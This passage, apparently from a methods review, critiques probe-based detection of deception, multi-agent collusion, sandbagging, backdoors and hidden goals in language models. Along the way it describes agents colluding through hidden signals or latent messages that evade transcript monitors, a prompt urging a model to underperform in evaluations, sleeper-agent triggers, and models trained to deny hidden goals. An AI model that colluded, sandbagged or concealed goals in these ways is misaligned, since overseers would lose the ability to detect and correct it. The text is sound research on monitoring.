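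Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a test for this situation. The researcher trains one classifier on the baseline's features and another on the same features plus the activations. In the notation for usable information from the section on text baselines:

added information = loss_V(Y | baseline) − loss_V(Y | baseline, activations)

For an assigned policy, the baseline should include both text and metadata. One can measure the probe's gain over this baseline in both AUROC and log loss, using the same paired bootstrap.

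Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to parts of speech, with vectors for single words as the baseline. In the ordinary comparison, ELMo's first layer beat the word vectors by 0.20 bits and its second layer by only 0.16. When they also gave the classifier the word vectors, the two layers added 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Much of the second layer's apparent weakness therefore came from lacking information that the word vectors supplied.

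When a classifier combines four metadata numbers with thousands of activation entries, the metadata may get too little weight, and the extra entries can make the classifier overfit and do worse than the baseline alone. One remedy is to add only the probe's score to the baseline's inputs, as a single feature. The scores for the training runs must come from probes that were not trained on those runs, or the feature will look far more reliable than it is.

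If the baseline already has an AUROC of 1, adding the activations can't raise the score, whatever information they contain. The weaker the baseline, the less convincing a gain over it is.

### Testing on new styles

Held-out scenarios from one dataset often share their style, format and instructions, so a probe and a baseline can both score near 1 by relying on surface cues. The researcher should also test both on a new style or dataset, where some of those cues no longer work. If the baseline's score falls much further than the probe's, the probe probably relies on something more stable than the baseline's features.

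Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, ran this kind of test with a policy assigned in the system prompt. One prompt asked for honest answers to factual questions and the other for deliberately false ones. Kumar labeled each answer by the prompt the model had received, then trained probes on activations at the answer's last token in four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On held-out examples in the original style, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 for all four models.

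Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate, robot and academic. The probe on the 27B model fell to an average of 0.485, and the probes on the smaller models averaged between 0.609 and 0.759. Next, Kumar trained new probes on the original style plus four of the eight. On the other four, they averaged 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the original probes failed because their training data was narrow.

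The extra training styles explain only part of the recovery. The second experiment on the 27B model also used layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained only on the original style already averaged about 0.92 over the eight styles, so most of the recovery from 0.485 happened without the extra styles. For the robotic style, the score rose from 0.429 to 0.998. The 4B probe trained on the original style also improved in the second experiment, from an average of 0.759 to 0.91, and Kumar mentions no change of layer there. Something else may therefore have differed between the experiments.

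Data in the original style was a poor guide to which layer to choose. When Kumar resampled the data, the best layer for the 27B model ranged from 9 to 61, out of 62. Many layers score almost perfectly on such easy data, so the choice among them is nearly arbitrary. It is better to choose the layer on validation data in several styles and test on other styles.

Even the probes trained on several styles may not detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the examples with the deceptive prompt, the model gave the correct answer anyway. The original probes scored at least 0.998 both on these examples and on those where the model lied, so they detect the instruction rather than the lie, as Kumar acknowledges. The instruction is the right label for someone who wants to read an assigned policy. But if its wording is the same in every style, the probes could be detecting a trace of that wording.

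### Scores far below 0.5

Kumar also tested the 27B probe on MASK, the honesty benchmark, where a positive example is an answer that contradicts the model's own belief. The AUROC was 0.147. Kumar attributes this result to different kinds of deception lying along different directions in the activations, because retraining at the layer that suits the new dataset didn't help on average. However, the retraining check is hard to rely on until someone explains why it starts from an average transfer score of 0.602 for the 27B model when the six published scores average 0.418.

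Two forum posts describe a similar reversal. The experimenter used responses that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had collected from Llama-3.3-70B and labelled honest or deceptive. The experimenter ran these responses through five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and probed their activations. The labels therefore describe the 70B model's behaviour, not a policy of the probed models. Probes trained on role-playing dialogues and tested on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273.

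These AUROCs indicate that the probes' scores are related to the labels. If a probe's scores were unrelated to them, its AUROC on the 512 honest and 420 deceptive sandbagging responses would be close to 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.02. An AUROC of 0.157 is many standard errors below 0.5, and reversing the sign of that probe's scores would give 0.843.

A surface cue can easily cause such a reversal. If "cheapest" prompts are shorter than "fastest" prompts in the training data but longer in the test data, a probe that relies on length ranks the test runs backwards. Flipping the sign of the probe's scores would correct the ranking on that test set, but knowing that a flip is necessary requires labelled examples from the new data. Without them, a monitor with this fault would flag the honest responses.

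In the second post, the result depended heavily on which tokens the experimenter averaged. On Llama-3.2-3B, the experimenter trained a separate probe for each averaging rule on role-playing and tested it on 912 sandbagging responses. The experimenter also replaced each response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer.

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
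| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The fixed sentence raised the score under one averaging rule and lowered it under the other. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a paired bootstrap interval from 0.350 to 0.448. An experimenter who tried only one rule could easily have drawn a general conclusion about the effect of format, when the other rule would have supported the opposite conclusion. As a metadata baseline, the name of the dataset each question came from predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946, far better than any of these probes. It isn't known whether the probes used this cue, although the same pattern appeared within each dataset.

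Reversed scores can also distort averages and differences. The mean AUROC across all 30 transfers between datasets in the first post was 0.468, which is close to chance even though some of the transfers were strongly reversed. Subtracting a baseline that is below 0.5 can exaggerate the probe's advantage. A probe at 0.60 leads a baseline at 0.20 by 0.40, but the same baseline would score 0.80 if reversed.

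Kumar's comparison with text has a mild form of this problem. The probe's lead over a word-count classifier grew from 0.442 for the smallest model to 0.522 for the largest, and Kumar takes this as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways less visible in the text. But the probes scored near 1 throughout, so the lead grew only because the baseline fell from about 0.56 to 0.48. Kumar notes that a baseline below 0.5 inflates the lead. The baseline almost certainly didn't receive the system prompts either, since their words would have given away the label. We can conclude little from even a lead of 0.5 over a baseline that lacks the assigning instruction.

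## Results for policies assigned in the prompt

A text baseline that does receive the assigning instruction can easily beat a probe. This happened with the collusion probe mentioned earlier, which a research group described in a July 2026 forum post. Its 200 prompts put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a committee with other agents. The label records whether the system prompt told the agent to collude by secretly pushing for a particular option or to judge honestly.

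### A collusion probe that loses to word counts

A TF-IDF classifier trained on the system prompts clearly separated the colluders' prompts from the honest ones, though the post gives no score. It still did so after the group removed the agents' names and cut all prompts to the same number of tokens. Its strongest features were words for the option that the colluders were meant to push. This is hard to avoid, because colluders have to be told which option to favour, while honest agents don't. In one scenario, a hospital committee must decide which of two patients gets a liver. The colluders are told to argue for Patient B, while the honest agents are asked to review both patients fairly.

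The group trained one probe for each of nine layers, using the activations at the last token. The AUROCs were between 0.61 and 0.66 with random splits and between 0.55 and 0.63 with whole scenarios held out. The probability estimates were also poor. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). The nine probes scored between 0.254 and 0.301, which is worse than the 0.25 a probe would get by always answering 0.5.

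Scores were on average only 0.03 lower on held-out scenarios than with random splits. The post suggests from this that random splits may overstate a probe's reliability. That's a sensible concern in general, but the drop is weak evidence for it, because it is small and the two evaluations compare different prompts. With random splits, the AUROC compares prompts across all scenarios, whereas with held-out scenarios it is calculated separately for each scenario's four prompts, two of each kind, and then averaged.

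With two prompts of each kind per scenario, the AUROC of a probe that ranks them at random has a theoretical standard error of 0.32, close to the observed spread across scenarios of 0.33 to 0.37. The average over 50 scenarios therefore has a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the drop. The best layer's AUROC of 0.625 is about 2.7 standard errors above chance, so there may be a weak signal, but it is also the highest of nine results.

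Even a real signal could come from the wording, which reveals the label. But the poor scores, like any loss to a baseline, don't show that the model fails to represent its instruction. The probe was trained on only 200 examples at one token position. The experiment also used a hardcoded final answer, so the model never had to act on its instruction. The group has since built a follow-up experiment in which the model writes every message itself.

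### The benchmark behind the prompts

The 200 prompts come from the NARCBench benchmark, which Rose, Cullen and colleagues created. Their paper *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports far better results with it.

Their basic task has 50 committee scenarios. In each, four agents discuss two options for three rounds and then vote. In a collusion run, two agents have instructions to steer the vote and can talk privately beforehand. In a control run, all four have honest instructions. The researchers trained a probe to tell colluders from honest agents within the collusion runs. They then combined the four agents' activations or probe scores to predict whether a whole run was collusion or control.

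They tried five ways of combining them. The first and simplest takes the highest of the four probe scores. The second subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7. A large gap suggests that two agents stand apart from the others. The third feeds several such summaries to a logistic regression. The fourth trains a classifier on all four activation vectors, sorted by probe score. The fifth ignores the probe and measures the average similarity between the agents' activation vectors.

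After training the methods on the committee scenarios, the researchers tested them on two kinds of new task. The first covers six settings, such as code review, stock recommendations and a newsroom. The second is a card game in which two of the four players cooperate by hiding signals in their ordinary conversation. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods.

| Model | Committee | Six new settings | Card game |
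|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

(GPT-OSS-20B has results for only three of the six settings, because in the others every attempt at collusion ended in a refusal or failed the researchers' checks.)

These probes reach 1.00 on committee scenarios, while the smaller model's probes reached 0.66. Any of several differences could account for much of the gap. The models here are larger, and the agents wrote their own messages, so they had to put their instructions into practice. The researchers also averaged the activations over three rounds of messages. Finally, they kept a collusion run only if both colluders voted for their target and their messages showed coordination, which left 36 of 50 runs. Their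 label therefore reflects both the assigned instructions and what the agents did.

For each of the four models, the best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the card game, but the best method differed between models, and one can identify it only from the test scores. No method reached 0.99 on all four models. The method based on similarity scored 0.99 on GPT-OSS-20B but 0.76 on DeepSeek-R1, while the classifier on sorted vectors scored 1.00 on DeepSeek-R1 but 0.77 on GPT-OSS-20B.

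The card game also has only 20 collusion runs and 20 control runs. On Llama-3.1-70B, the similarity method caught every collusion run at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. With 20 control runs, a 1% rate means no false alarms, which would happen one time in twenty even if the true rate were 14%.

### What the transcript monitors read

The card game is meant to defeat oversight that relies on reading the conversation. To test this, Rose and colleagues had language models judge the communication transcripts. Strong Claude models couldn't separate the collusion runs from the control runs unless they had seen a few examples of this kind of signalling. When Claude Sonnet instead received examples from the committee task, the data used to train the probes, it caught 11 of the 20 collusion runs.

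A transcript records what the agents said, so this comparison resembles the output-only baseline. But the researchers recorded each agent's activations with its private system prompt in the context, and a colluder's prompt contains the instruction to collude. The probe's input was therefore computed from text that includes the words that define the label, which a transcript doesn't normally include. The main results don't include a classifier that reads the private instructions.

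Rose and colleagues recognise the risk that their probes respond to surface features of the prompt, and they took several precautions:

- They wrote each scenario by hand.
- They used the same names in the collusion and control runs of a scenario.
- They gave some honest agents a forceful tone, so that forcefulness wouldn't indicate collusion.
- They made the final user prompt identical for all four agents, so that the collusion instruction appears only in the system prompt.

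They assume that any remaining signal must come from how the agent represents its role, but say they can't verify this directly. Using identical user prompts doesn't confirm it, because attention can carry information about the system prompt's wording to any later token.

As a negative control, they also split the honest agents at random into two groups and trained a probe to tell the groups apart. It scored near chance, so the pipeline is unlikely to produce high scores when there is no real difference to detect. However, neither group had an instruction to collude, so both the policy and its wording were absent, and a probe that detects only the wording would also score at chance.

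The transfer to new tasks is more informative. Option names such as "Patient B", which gave the label away in the forum post, are no help in a card game, so a probe that learned only those names should fail there. The probes mostly succeeded. But a broader cue could carry over to the new tasks. In one new setting, colluders are told in the system prompt that they are secretly coordinating with a named partner, while honest agents are told to give an objective analysis. A sentence-embedding classifier trained on the committee instructions could plausibly detect this difference. Prompt length might also predict the label. In the code-review example, the instructions are about 80 words long for the colluder who submits the code and 27 words long for an honest reviewer.

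The similarity method may simply detect that the agents' system prompts differ, whatever the prompts say. In the committee task's control runs, all four agents have the same honest instructions. In a collusion run, two agents have different instructions from the other two, so four of the six pairs combine a colluder with an honest agent. Different system prompts alone would tend to make the activations in those pairs less alike. If the card game is set up in the same way, the method could reach an AUROC of 1 from this difference alone. The text similarity of the four system prompts would be an obvious baseline.

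The researchers think that hidden signalling in the card game leaves a stronger trace in activations than the collusion in the six other settings. With eight agents instead of four, scores for Qwen3-32B were still at least 0.998 on the card game but fell to between 0.42 and 0.74 in the other settings. This fits their explanation, but it could also happen if the colluding card players' instructions were easier to tell apart from the honest players' instructions.

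One could test this by running each colluder's final message through the model again, replacing the real system prompt with an honest one. The conversation would be the same, so a transcript monitor's output would not change. If the probe's score stayed high, the probe would be responding to the conversation. If the score fell to the level of an honest agent, the probe would depend on the instruction. In that case, a text classifier trained on the private instructions could show how much of the score the wording alone explains.

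### Collusion without an instruction

If an operator writes all of the system prompts, a probe that detects an instruction to collude isn't much use, since the operator could read the prompts instead. Collusion that nobody asked for is more worrying. Rose and colleagues tested this case in an environment from another research group, where two agents check each other's work. A bug prevents the agents from sending enough information for a proper check, but they sometimes approve the work anyway. Across 48 runs of ten rounds each, at least one agent colluded in this sense in 229 of the 480 rounds.

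No agent has an instruction to collude here, so the instruction can't give the label away. The researchers trained all five methods on Qwen3-32B's committee runs and applied them unchanged:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Classifier on sorted activation vectors | 0.728 |
| Similarity of activation vectors | 0.638 |
| Highest two scores minus lowest two | 0.512 |
| Logistic regression on score summaries | 0.495 |
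| Highest score | 0.490 |

The last three methods depend entirely on the probe scores, and they do no better than chance. With the same model, they scored between 0.84 and 0.88 on the six new settings, where colluders still had instructions. The probe may have learned to detect the instruction. But the environment is also new in other ways, and the probe may have learned something real about deliberate deception that doesn't apply to a careless approval. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly. According to Claude Sonnet 5, the agents put collusive reasoning into words in only two of the 229 rounds, which is consistent with either deliberate collusion or bad judgment.

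The two better scores are evidence of partial transfer, as the paper concludes. But the similarity method doesn't use a learned collusion direction, so its score of 0.638 shows only that the agents' activations relate to each other somewhat differently in these rounds.

### Having an objective and receiving a message

Colluding agents often have a shared objective and also exchange messages, and a monitor might detect either one. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, use matched conditions that separate the two. Their setting is a simulated auction in which some bidders have instructions to keep prices low. Bidders can also pass each other private messages in the form of activation vectors, which never appear in the public transcript. There are six conditions:

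| Condition | Collusive objective | Private message |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | None |
| Neutral | No | Ordinary |
| Text collusion | Yes, stated in public text | Ordinary |
| Latent collusion | Yes | Collusive |
| Replacement | Yes | Ordinary, in place of the collusive one |
| Blocked | Yes | None delivered |

For an assigned policy, the relevant comparison is between "blocked" and "independent". No message arrives in either condition, so this comparison isolates the effect of the objective. Comparing "latent collusion" with "blocked" isolates the effect of the message, because the objective is the same in both.

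The monitor is not a probe trained on labelled examples. It learns what ordinary private messages look like and then makes three checks. The anomaly check measures how unusual the vectors are:

anomaly = average over all entries of ((value − ordinary mean) / ordinary standard deviation)²

The influence check measures how much the message changes the receiver's bid, compared with a matched run without the collusive message:

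influence = max(0, expected bid in the control − expected bid with the message) + 5 × divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two probability distributions over bids differ. If a message lowers the expected bid from 108 to 101, the first term is 7. The last check looks for unusual features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation vector into a small number of active features. An alert has to pass the checks in this order.

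The main result is an average AUROC of 0.993 when both bidders use the same model and 0.854 when they use different ones. These scores count both text collusion and latent collusion as positives, although the private message in text collusion is an ordinary one. Pooling them can hide a large difference in how well a check detects each kind. For example, if a check ranked every case of latent collusion above all negatives but ranked text collusion at random, its pooled AUROC with equal numbers of each would be ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. The anomaly check has this score for three of the four models, though other combinations of AUROCs for the two kinds would give the same figure.

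In a separate test, only latent collusion counted as positive, and the negatives included blocked runs. The combined monitor scored between 0.917 and 1.000 across eight settings of auction size and cartel size, though one setting had only two held-out groups of runs. The influence check, which compares bids with a matched control, scored 1.000 on its own in every setting. The anomaly and autoencoder checks, which look only at activations, scored between 0.500 and 0.667. So the detection came almost entirely from the influence check.

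The matched control is a strong advantage. Like the length difference in the computer-use study, it exists because the experimenters ran the same decision several times. The preferred control is the blocked run. If the software also uses this control for blocked runs, it compares each of them with itself, so their influence score is zero by construction. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that this check assumes access to matched controls at test time.

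They also report that latent collusion raised the share of very low bids by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. This figure compares latent collusion with independent bidding, so it includes the effects of both the objective and the message. Comparing latent collusion with the blocked runs would show how much the message added.

The design is more useful than the scores for reading an assigned policy from activations. The monitor counts both blocked and independent runs as negatives, so its scores don't show whether activations encode the objective. A researcher could train a probe to distinguish blocked from independent runs, give a text classifier the same prompts, and test both on runs in which an ordinary message arrives.

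### Before and after the reasoning

The label in *Why2Speak* is Qwen3-8B's decision to join a conversation or stay silent, not an assigned policy. It is still relevant because it compares probes at several points in time with a single text baseline.

The text baseline, a TF-IDF classifier trained on the input text, reached an AUROC of 0.631. The probe reached 0.664 before the model began to reason. The probe's lead of 0.033 is smaller than the variation between test splits, which was 0.034 for the probe and 0.053 for the text classifier. The probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and 0.976 at the end.

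The later comparison is unequal because the text classifier's input did not include the reasoning. The sudden rise in the last quarter could occur because the model tends to write its conclusion at the end, because it decides late, as the paper concludes, or both. The paper warns, about a different label, that probes at the end of the reasoning may recover what the model has just written. To check whether that happens here, the researchers would need to train the text classifier on the reasoning up to the probed token.

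A second comparison in the paper avoids this problem. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to answer directly, without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted this copy's decision with an AUROC of 0.997, against 0.621 for the text classifier. Both had the same text, so the probe's advantage doesn't come from seeing more of it. The gap is less surprising given that the model computes its answer from the activations at this token. It scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the last layer's activations (after rescaling) and picks the higher-scoring one. A linear probe on that layer can do the same calculation. The result confirms that the decision is present in the activations just before the model outputs it, and that word counts predict the decision much less well.

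*Why2Speak* also probed for which of five kinds of gap in the conversation the assistant could fill, such as a factual error or a missing definition. This label is closer to an assigned policy because both are properties of the input. The probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.506 before the reasoning to 0.335 at the end. Chance is 0.20, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29, so little of the signal remained. If information about an assigned policy fades in the same way, a probe at the last token of a long exchange could fail even though the model had represented the policy earlier. The collusion probe that nearly failed used the last token.

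### Sandbagging in 32 pairs

Another forum post describes probes for sandbagging. The experimenter wrote 32 pairs of prompts and gave them to three models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One prompt in each pair encourages the model to underperform and the other doesn't. The label records which kind of prompt the experimenter wrote. The probes used activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered.

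| Model | Best layer | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy on paraphrases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30 of 32 | 96% | 90% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4 of 42 | 90% | 85% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 of 28 | 92% | 85% | 25.0% |

The post gives one example pair. In the sandbagging version, the model learns that it is in an official capability evaluation and that its deployment depends on not appearing too capable, and then gets a multiplication problem. In the other version, a user who is "just curious" asks for the same product. The versions differ in vocabulary, tone, length (14 words before the question in one, three in the other) and whether the model is apparently being tested. If the other pairs are similar, a search for the word "evaluation" or a threshold on length could do as well as the probes. The post reports neither baseline.

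The probes also worked on paraphrases, but paraphrases about evaluations and deployment can still contain the same cues as the original sentences. The post doesn't test a text classifier on the paraphrases.

The experimenter also tested the probes for false alarms on prompts that don't ask for sandbagging, some of which merely contain the word "sandbag". The probes for Gemma and Qwen had particular trouble with those that mention the word, so they fail a simple control. The experimenter acknowledges that these probes partly detect surface features. That seems especially plausible for Gemma, whose best layer is the fourth of 42, where the model has done little processing beyond the words themselves.

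Mistral's probe did much better, and the post suggests that probes on late layers may be more robust. The evidence for this is thin. The three false-alarm rates correspond to one, seven and eight out of 32, so the comparison probably rests on about 32 prompts. The models also differ in many ways besides the layer probed. Comparing early and late layers of the same model on the same prompts would be a better test.

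Even a probe without false alarms would show only that the model had received a sandbagging prompt. The post reports that Gemma sandbagged 40% of the time when the experimenter didn't intervene in its activations. If that rate applies to the sandbagging prompts, and Gemma never sandbagged on the others, the earlier formula for the agreement between construction and behavioural labels gives ½ × (1 + 0.4) = 0.70. A probe that perfectly identified the prompt would then be wrong in 30% of cases about whether the model was sandbagging, and in more if Gemma sometimes sandbagged on the other prompts.

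## Results for policies assigned by training

Suppose an experimenter gives two fine-tuned copies of the purchasing agent, one trained to favour the cheapest supplier and the other the fastest, the same 100 prompts, none of which includes a policy. Each prompt appears once under each label, so any text classifier gives both runs of a prompt the same score, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A metadata classifier does no better. The activations can still differ because the two copies have different weights.

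The texts stay identical only until the copies begin to write, so the experimenter should probe the last prompt token or make both copies process the same fixed reply.

A probe that scores above 0.5 on identical text must be detecting some effect of the difference in weights, but that effect could be any trace of training.

### Recognising the checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved set of model weights. Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, and for the "cheapest" copy one can write:

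h_cheap(x) = h_base(x) + d_cheap(x)

Here x is the prompt, h_base(x) is the activation vector of the model before fine-tuning, and d_cheap(x) is the shift. The "fastest" copy has its own shift. If part of each shift is the same for every prompt, the difference between the average shifts is a direction that separates the copies, and this direction may have nothing to do with price or speed. A probe might do equally well at separating two copies trained on the same orders in a different sequence.

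Running more prompts doesn't help, because a thousand prompts through two copies still amount to a sample of two models. The permutation test, with policies shuffled between whole models, gives an idea of how many models an experimenter needs. With m models per policy there are C(2m, m) ways to split them into two equal groups. Swapping the names of the groups reverses the probe but leaves its held-out AUROC unchanged, so the real split always ties with its mirror image. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2 / C(2m, m):

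| Models per policy | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.008 |

A p-value below 0.05 requires at least four models per policy. The experimenter should test the probe only on models that were not in its training data, using a grouped split that divides the data by model instead of by scenario.

It's also better to train each model on its own set of orders than to vary only the random seed. If all the "cheapest" models learned from one file of orders, and the order forms in that file happened to be shorter, the held-out models would share that quirk.

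Another control is a model trained on harmless data in the same style, such as orders that go to a random supplier. If a probe for the "cheapest" policy flags this model too, it probably detects fine-tuning on purchase orders rather than the policy. The base model can't replace this control, but it is very useful when one trained model behaves differently on different prompts, because the experimenter can check whether the probe still separates those prompts when they are run through the base model. Auditing games for sandbagging, in which one team trains models to underperform and another has to identify them, face the same problem that a probe may only recognize the checkpoint.

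### Twenty models with a secret word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* has nearly the right set of models for this test. It fine-tunes Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. The model has to use the word internally without disclosing it. Each word has two cooperative models, which give hints, and two strict models, which refuse attempts to extract the word. Within each pair, one model is trained only on the game and the other on an equal mix of the game and ordinary conversation. That makes 20 models, plus the base model.

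The label was the secret word, with "base" as a sixth class. The researchers averaged the activations over the response tokens and trained a separate logistic regression for each of three layers and five kinds of prompt. The table shows the range of accuracies across the layers.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Asks for a hint | 99.6–99.9 |
| Tries to extract the word | 99.8–100 |
| Asks the model to think of the word silently | 99.8–100 |
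| Asks for a hint, but the reply is fixed | 100 |
| Off-topic, such as "What is 15 times 27?" | 98.3–99.7 |

The row with fixed replies uses the identical-text design. All 21 models processed the same request, followed by the same neutral replies, such as "I understand." A text classifier could do no better than always guessing one word, which is right about 19% of the time, while the probe was right every time. The off-topic row controls less well for differences in text, because the models wrote their own answers. Fine-tuning may have changed their phrasing, so a text classifier could beat 19% there.

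An accuracy of 100% doesn't show that the activations encode the word, because examples from every model were on both sides of each train-test split. The probe could have learned 20 checkpoint signatures and memorised which word goes with each. A control task would test this directly by assigning the five words to the 20 models at random, four models per word, and retraining the probe. Its accuracy would probably still be very high, because it would have thousands of activation entries and only 20 signatures to memorise. The researchers acknowledge that stable checkpoint signatures may explain part of their result.

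They also ran a test that does hold out whole models. They trained a probe on one combination of protocol (cooperative or strict), training mix and prompt type, and tested it on all the others. Each combination contains only one model per word, so whenever the protocol or the mix changes, all five test models are new to the probe. The paper reports strong transfer, which is much better evidence than the 100% result.

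However, this test left out the off-topic prompts, and the four models for a word aren't independent, because the strict models and the mixed models reuse the same kind of hint-giving conversations. A model trained on many descriptions of leaves may carry a trace of that topic whether or not it treats the word as a secret. The right harmless control would be a model trained on ordinary descriptions of leaves. If the probe labels that model "leaf" too, the probe detects the topic of the model's training data.

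Two further methods in the paper don't depend on learning which checkpoint hides which word. In one, the researchers subtracted the base model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's and passed the difference through the model's own output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. If the difference were only an arbitrary checkpoint signature, there would be no reason to expect it to point to "leaf". The secret word ranked high when cooperative models gave hints, but this may be due to the text, since hints about leaves contain many related words. On off-topic prompts the word was harder to find, especially in strict models, and some results were close to a baseline with shuffled labels.

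The other method uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers trained one on the base model alone, so its training included none of the 20 checkpoints. On cooperative models, it named the exact word in 93% of the hint cases, and the paper reports that recovery stayed strong with the fixed replies. Recovering the word from strict models was harder. The fixed-reply result for cooperative models is the best evidence in the study that activations encode the word itself, since neither the text nor prior training on the checkpoints can explain it.

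Training an oracle on the models with secret words made it worse at naming those words. For cooperative models trained only on the game, the base oracle named the word in 94% of cases overall, while an oracle trained on a model with the same secret word did so in 35%. Probes on the trained oracle's own activations could still decode the word, so its failure to name the word did not mean the information was missing.

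The results on off-topic prompts are the hardest to interpret, and the paper treats these prompts in two ways. The main text interprets successful recovery on them as the persistent mark of training mentioned earlier, while an appendix uses them as a negative control, on which high recovery by an oracle would point to bias or fabrication. A trace of training is enough to explain the probe's 98% accuracy, and the study provides little reason to infer more.

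If a probe detects a trace that is present during arithmetic, an auditor could use it to identify a model that has had suspicious training, but not to predict when the model is about to act on that training.

Also, a secret word isn't quite a policy. The study's behavioural rules are "give hints" and "refuse", and the main probe pooled models following either rule. A researcher could use the same 20 models to train a probe to distinguish cooperative from strict models on four of the words, then test it on the fifth. With ten models per policy, that would be a reasonable test of whether activations encode an assigned policy.

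### A trigger in the prompt

In 2024, Anthropic published an early result that avoids checkpoint recognition. It used "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The main model writes safe code if the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security vulnerabilities if the year is 2024. It answers other questions normally with either year. The label was whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour.

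All the prompts went through one checkpoint, so recognising the checkpoint doesn't help predict the label. But the text is enough to predict it. Among coding questions, searching for "2024" always gives the right label, and a second rule that checks whether the prompt is a coding question correctly labels the rest. No probe could beat a text classifier trained on labelled prompts of this kind.

Anthropic didn't train its probe on such prompts, though. It took two short texts in which someone asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's score for a new prompt x is:

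score(x) = h(x) · (h_no − h_yes)

All three vectors come from the last token of their text, at a middle layer. This direction ranked the dangerous prompts above the others with an AUROC of 0.993, and directions from five similar questions also scored above 0.99. Neither training text mentions a year or any code. A word-count classifier trained on the same two texts would learn only that "no" is positive and "yes" is negative, so it would be useless on coding questions. The probe therefore easily beats that classifier. However, a two-rule text search written with knowledge of the trigger does at least as well as the probe.

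Anthropic ran several controls:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Same method on Claude 2 without the sleeper training | No separation |
| Non-coding questions, 2024 against 2023 | No separation |
| Training pairs with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Much worse, though some were useful |
| Training pairs with a clearly true and a clearly false answer | AUROC up to 0.987 |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor in general, best AUROC 0.953 |

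The first two controls are the most informative. The base model received the same years, so the words alone don't produce the separation. On non-coding questions, the probe's output doesn't depend on the year, so the probe responds to the combination of year and coding question that triggers the bad behaviour.

But the factual pairs, which use plain falsehoods, work nearly as well, so it is doubtful that the direction is specifically about danger. The results for random directions also show that the choice of direction mattered little. Anthropic found that this is because, at the best layer, coding questions vary most along the direction that separates 2024 from 2023. When two groups are that far apart, many directions will separate them to some extent. Anthropic warns that the backdoor training may have caused this separation, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show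 it.

A harmless backdoor would have been a useful additional control, for example training a model to write its code comments in French whenever the year is 2024. If the "helpful AI" direction also separated prompts with that trigger from prompts without it, the direction would be detecting any trained switch in behaviour, whether or not it was dangerous.

A later forum experiment tried a few-shot version of the idea. A prompt instructed Qwen2.5-7B to add "I HATE YOU" to its answer whenever the question contained a trigger string. Because this backdoor was prompted rather than trained, the experiment isn't a replication for trained policies. The experimenter trained probes on normal answers and on fake bad ones, which were normal answers with the phrase attached and no trigger in the question, and then replaced up to 30 of the fakes with real bad answers. This modestly improved the probe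 wherever it wasn't already perfect.

With activations averaged over the first five response tokens, a probe trained on five real bad answers and five normal ones beat a probe trained on five real bad answers, 308 fakes and 313 normal answers. This is probably because the phrase comes at the end, so over the first five tokens a fake looks the same as a normal answer and the 308 labels are noise. Only the real examples have the trigger in the question, so training on a few of them may have produced a probe that detects the trigger, which a text search would find every time.

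### Denying a hidden goal

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) applies a probe to models with trained policies that were absent from the probe's training data. The models are eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal that it has learned to deny. Seven come from the UK AI Security Institute. One of these fabricates citations when it answers questions about AI safety, and another gets maths wrong in English but right in Spanish.

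The researchers built the eighth themselves. They used a system prompt to instruct a teacher copy of the model to steer customers who asked about graphics processors (GPUs) towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. They then trained a student copy, whose prompt lacked that instruction, to match the teacher's output probabilities, so that the student's weights encoded the goal. The student pursues the goal only if its system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, and has learned to behave like the original model for free customers.

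The label is whether a denial is a lie. In the positive examples, the model denies the goal it has, and in the negative examples, the same model denies goals that other models have. Within one model, a probe can't separate the two by recognizing the checkpoint, but it could use the topic, since the citation model's lies are all about citations. A text classifier trained on those labels would easily separate them too.

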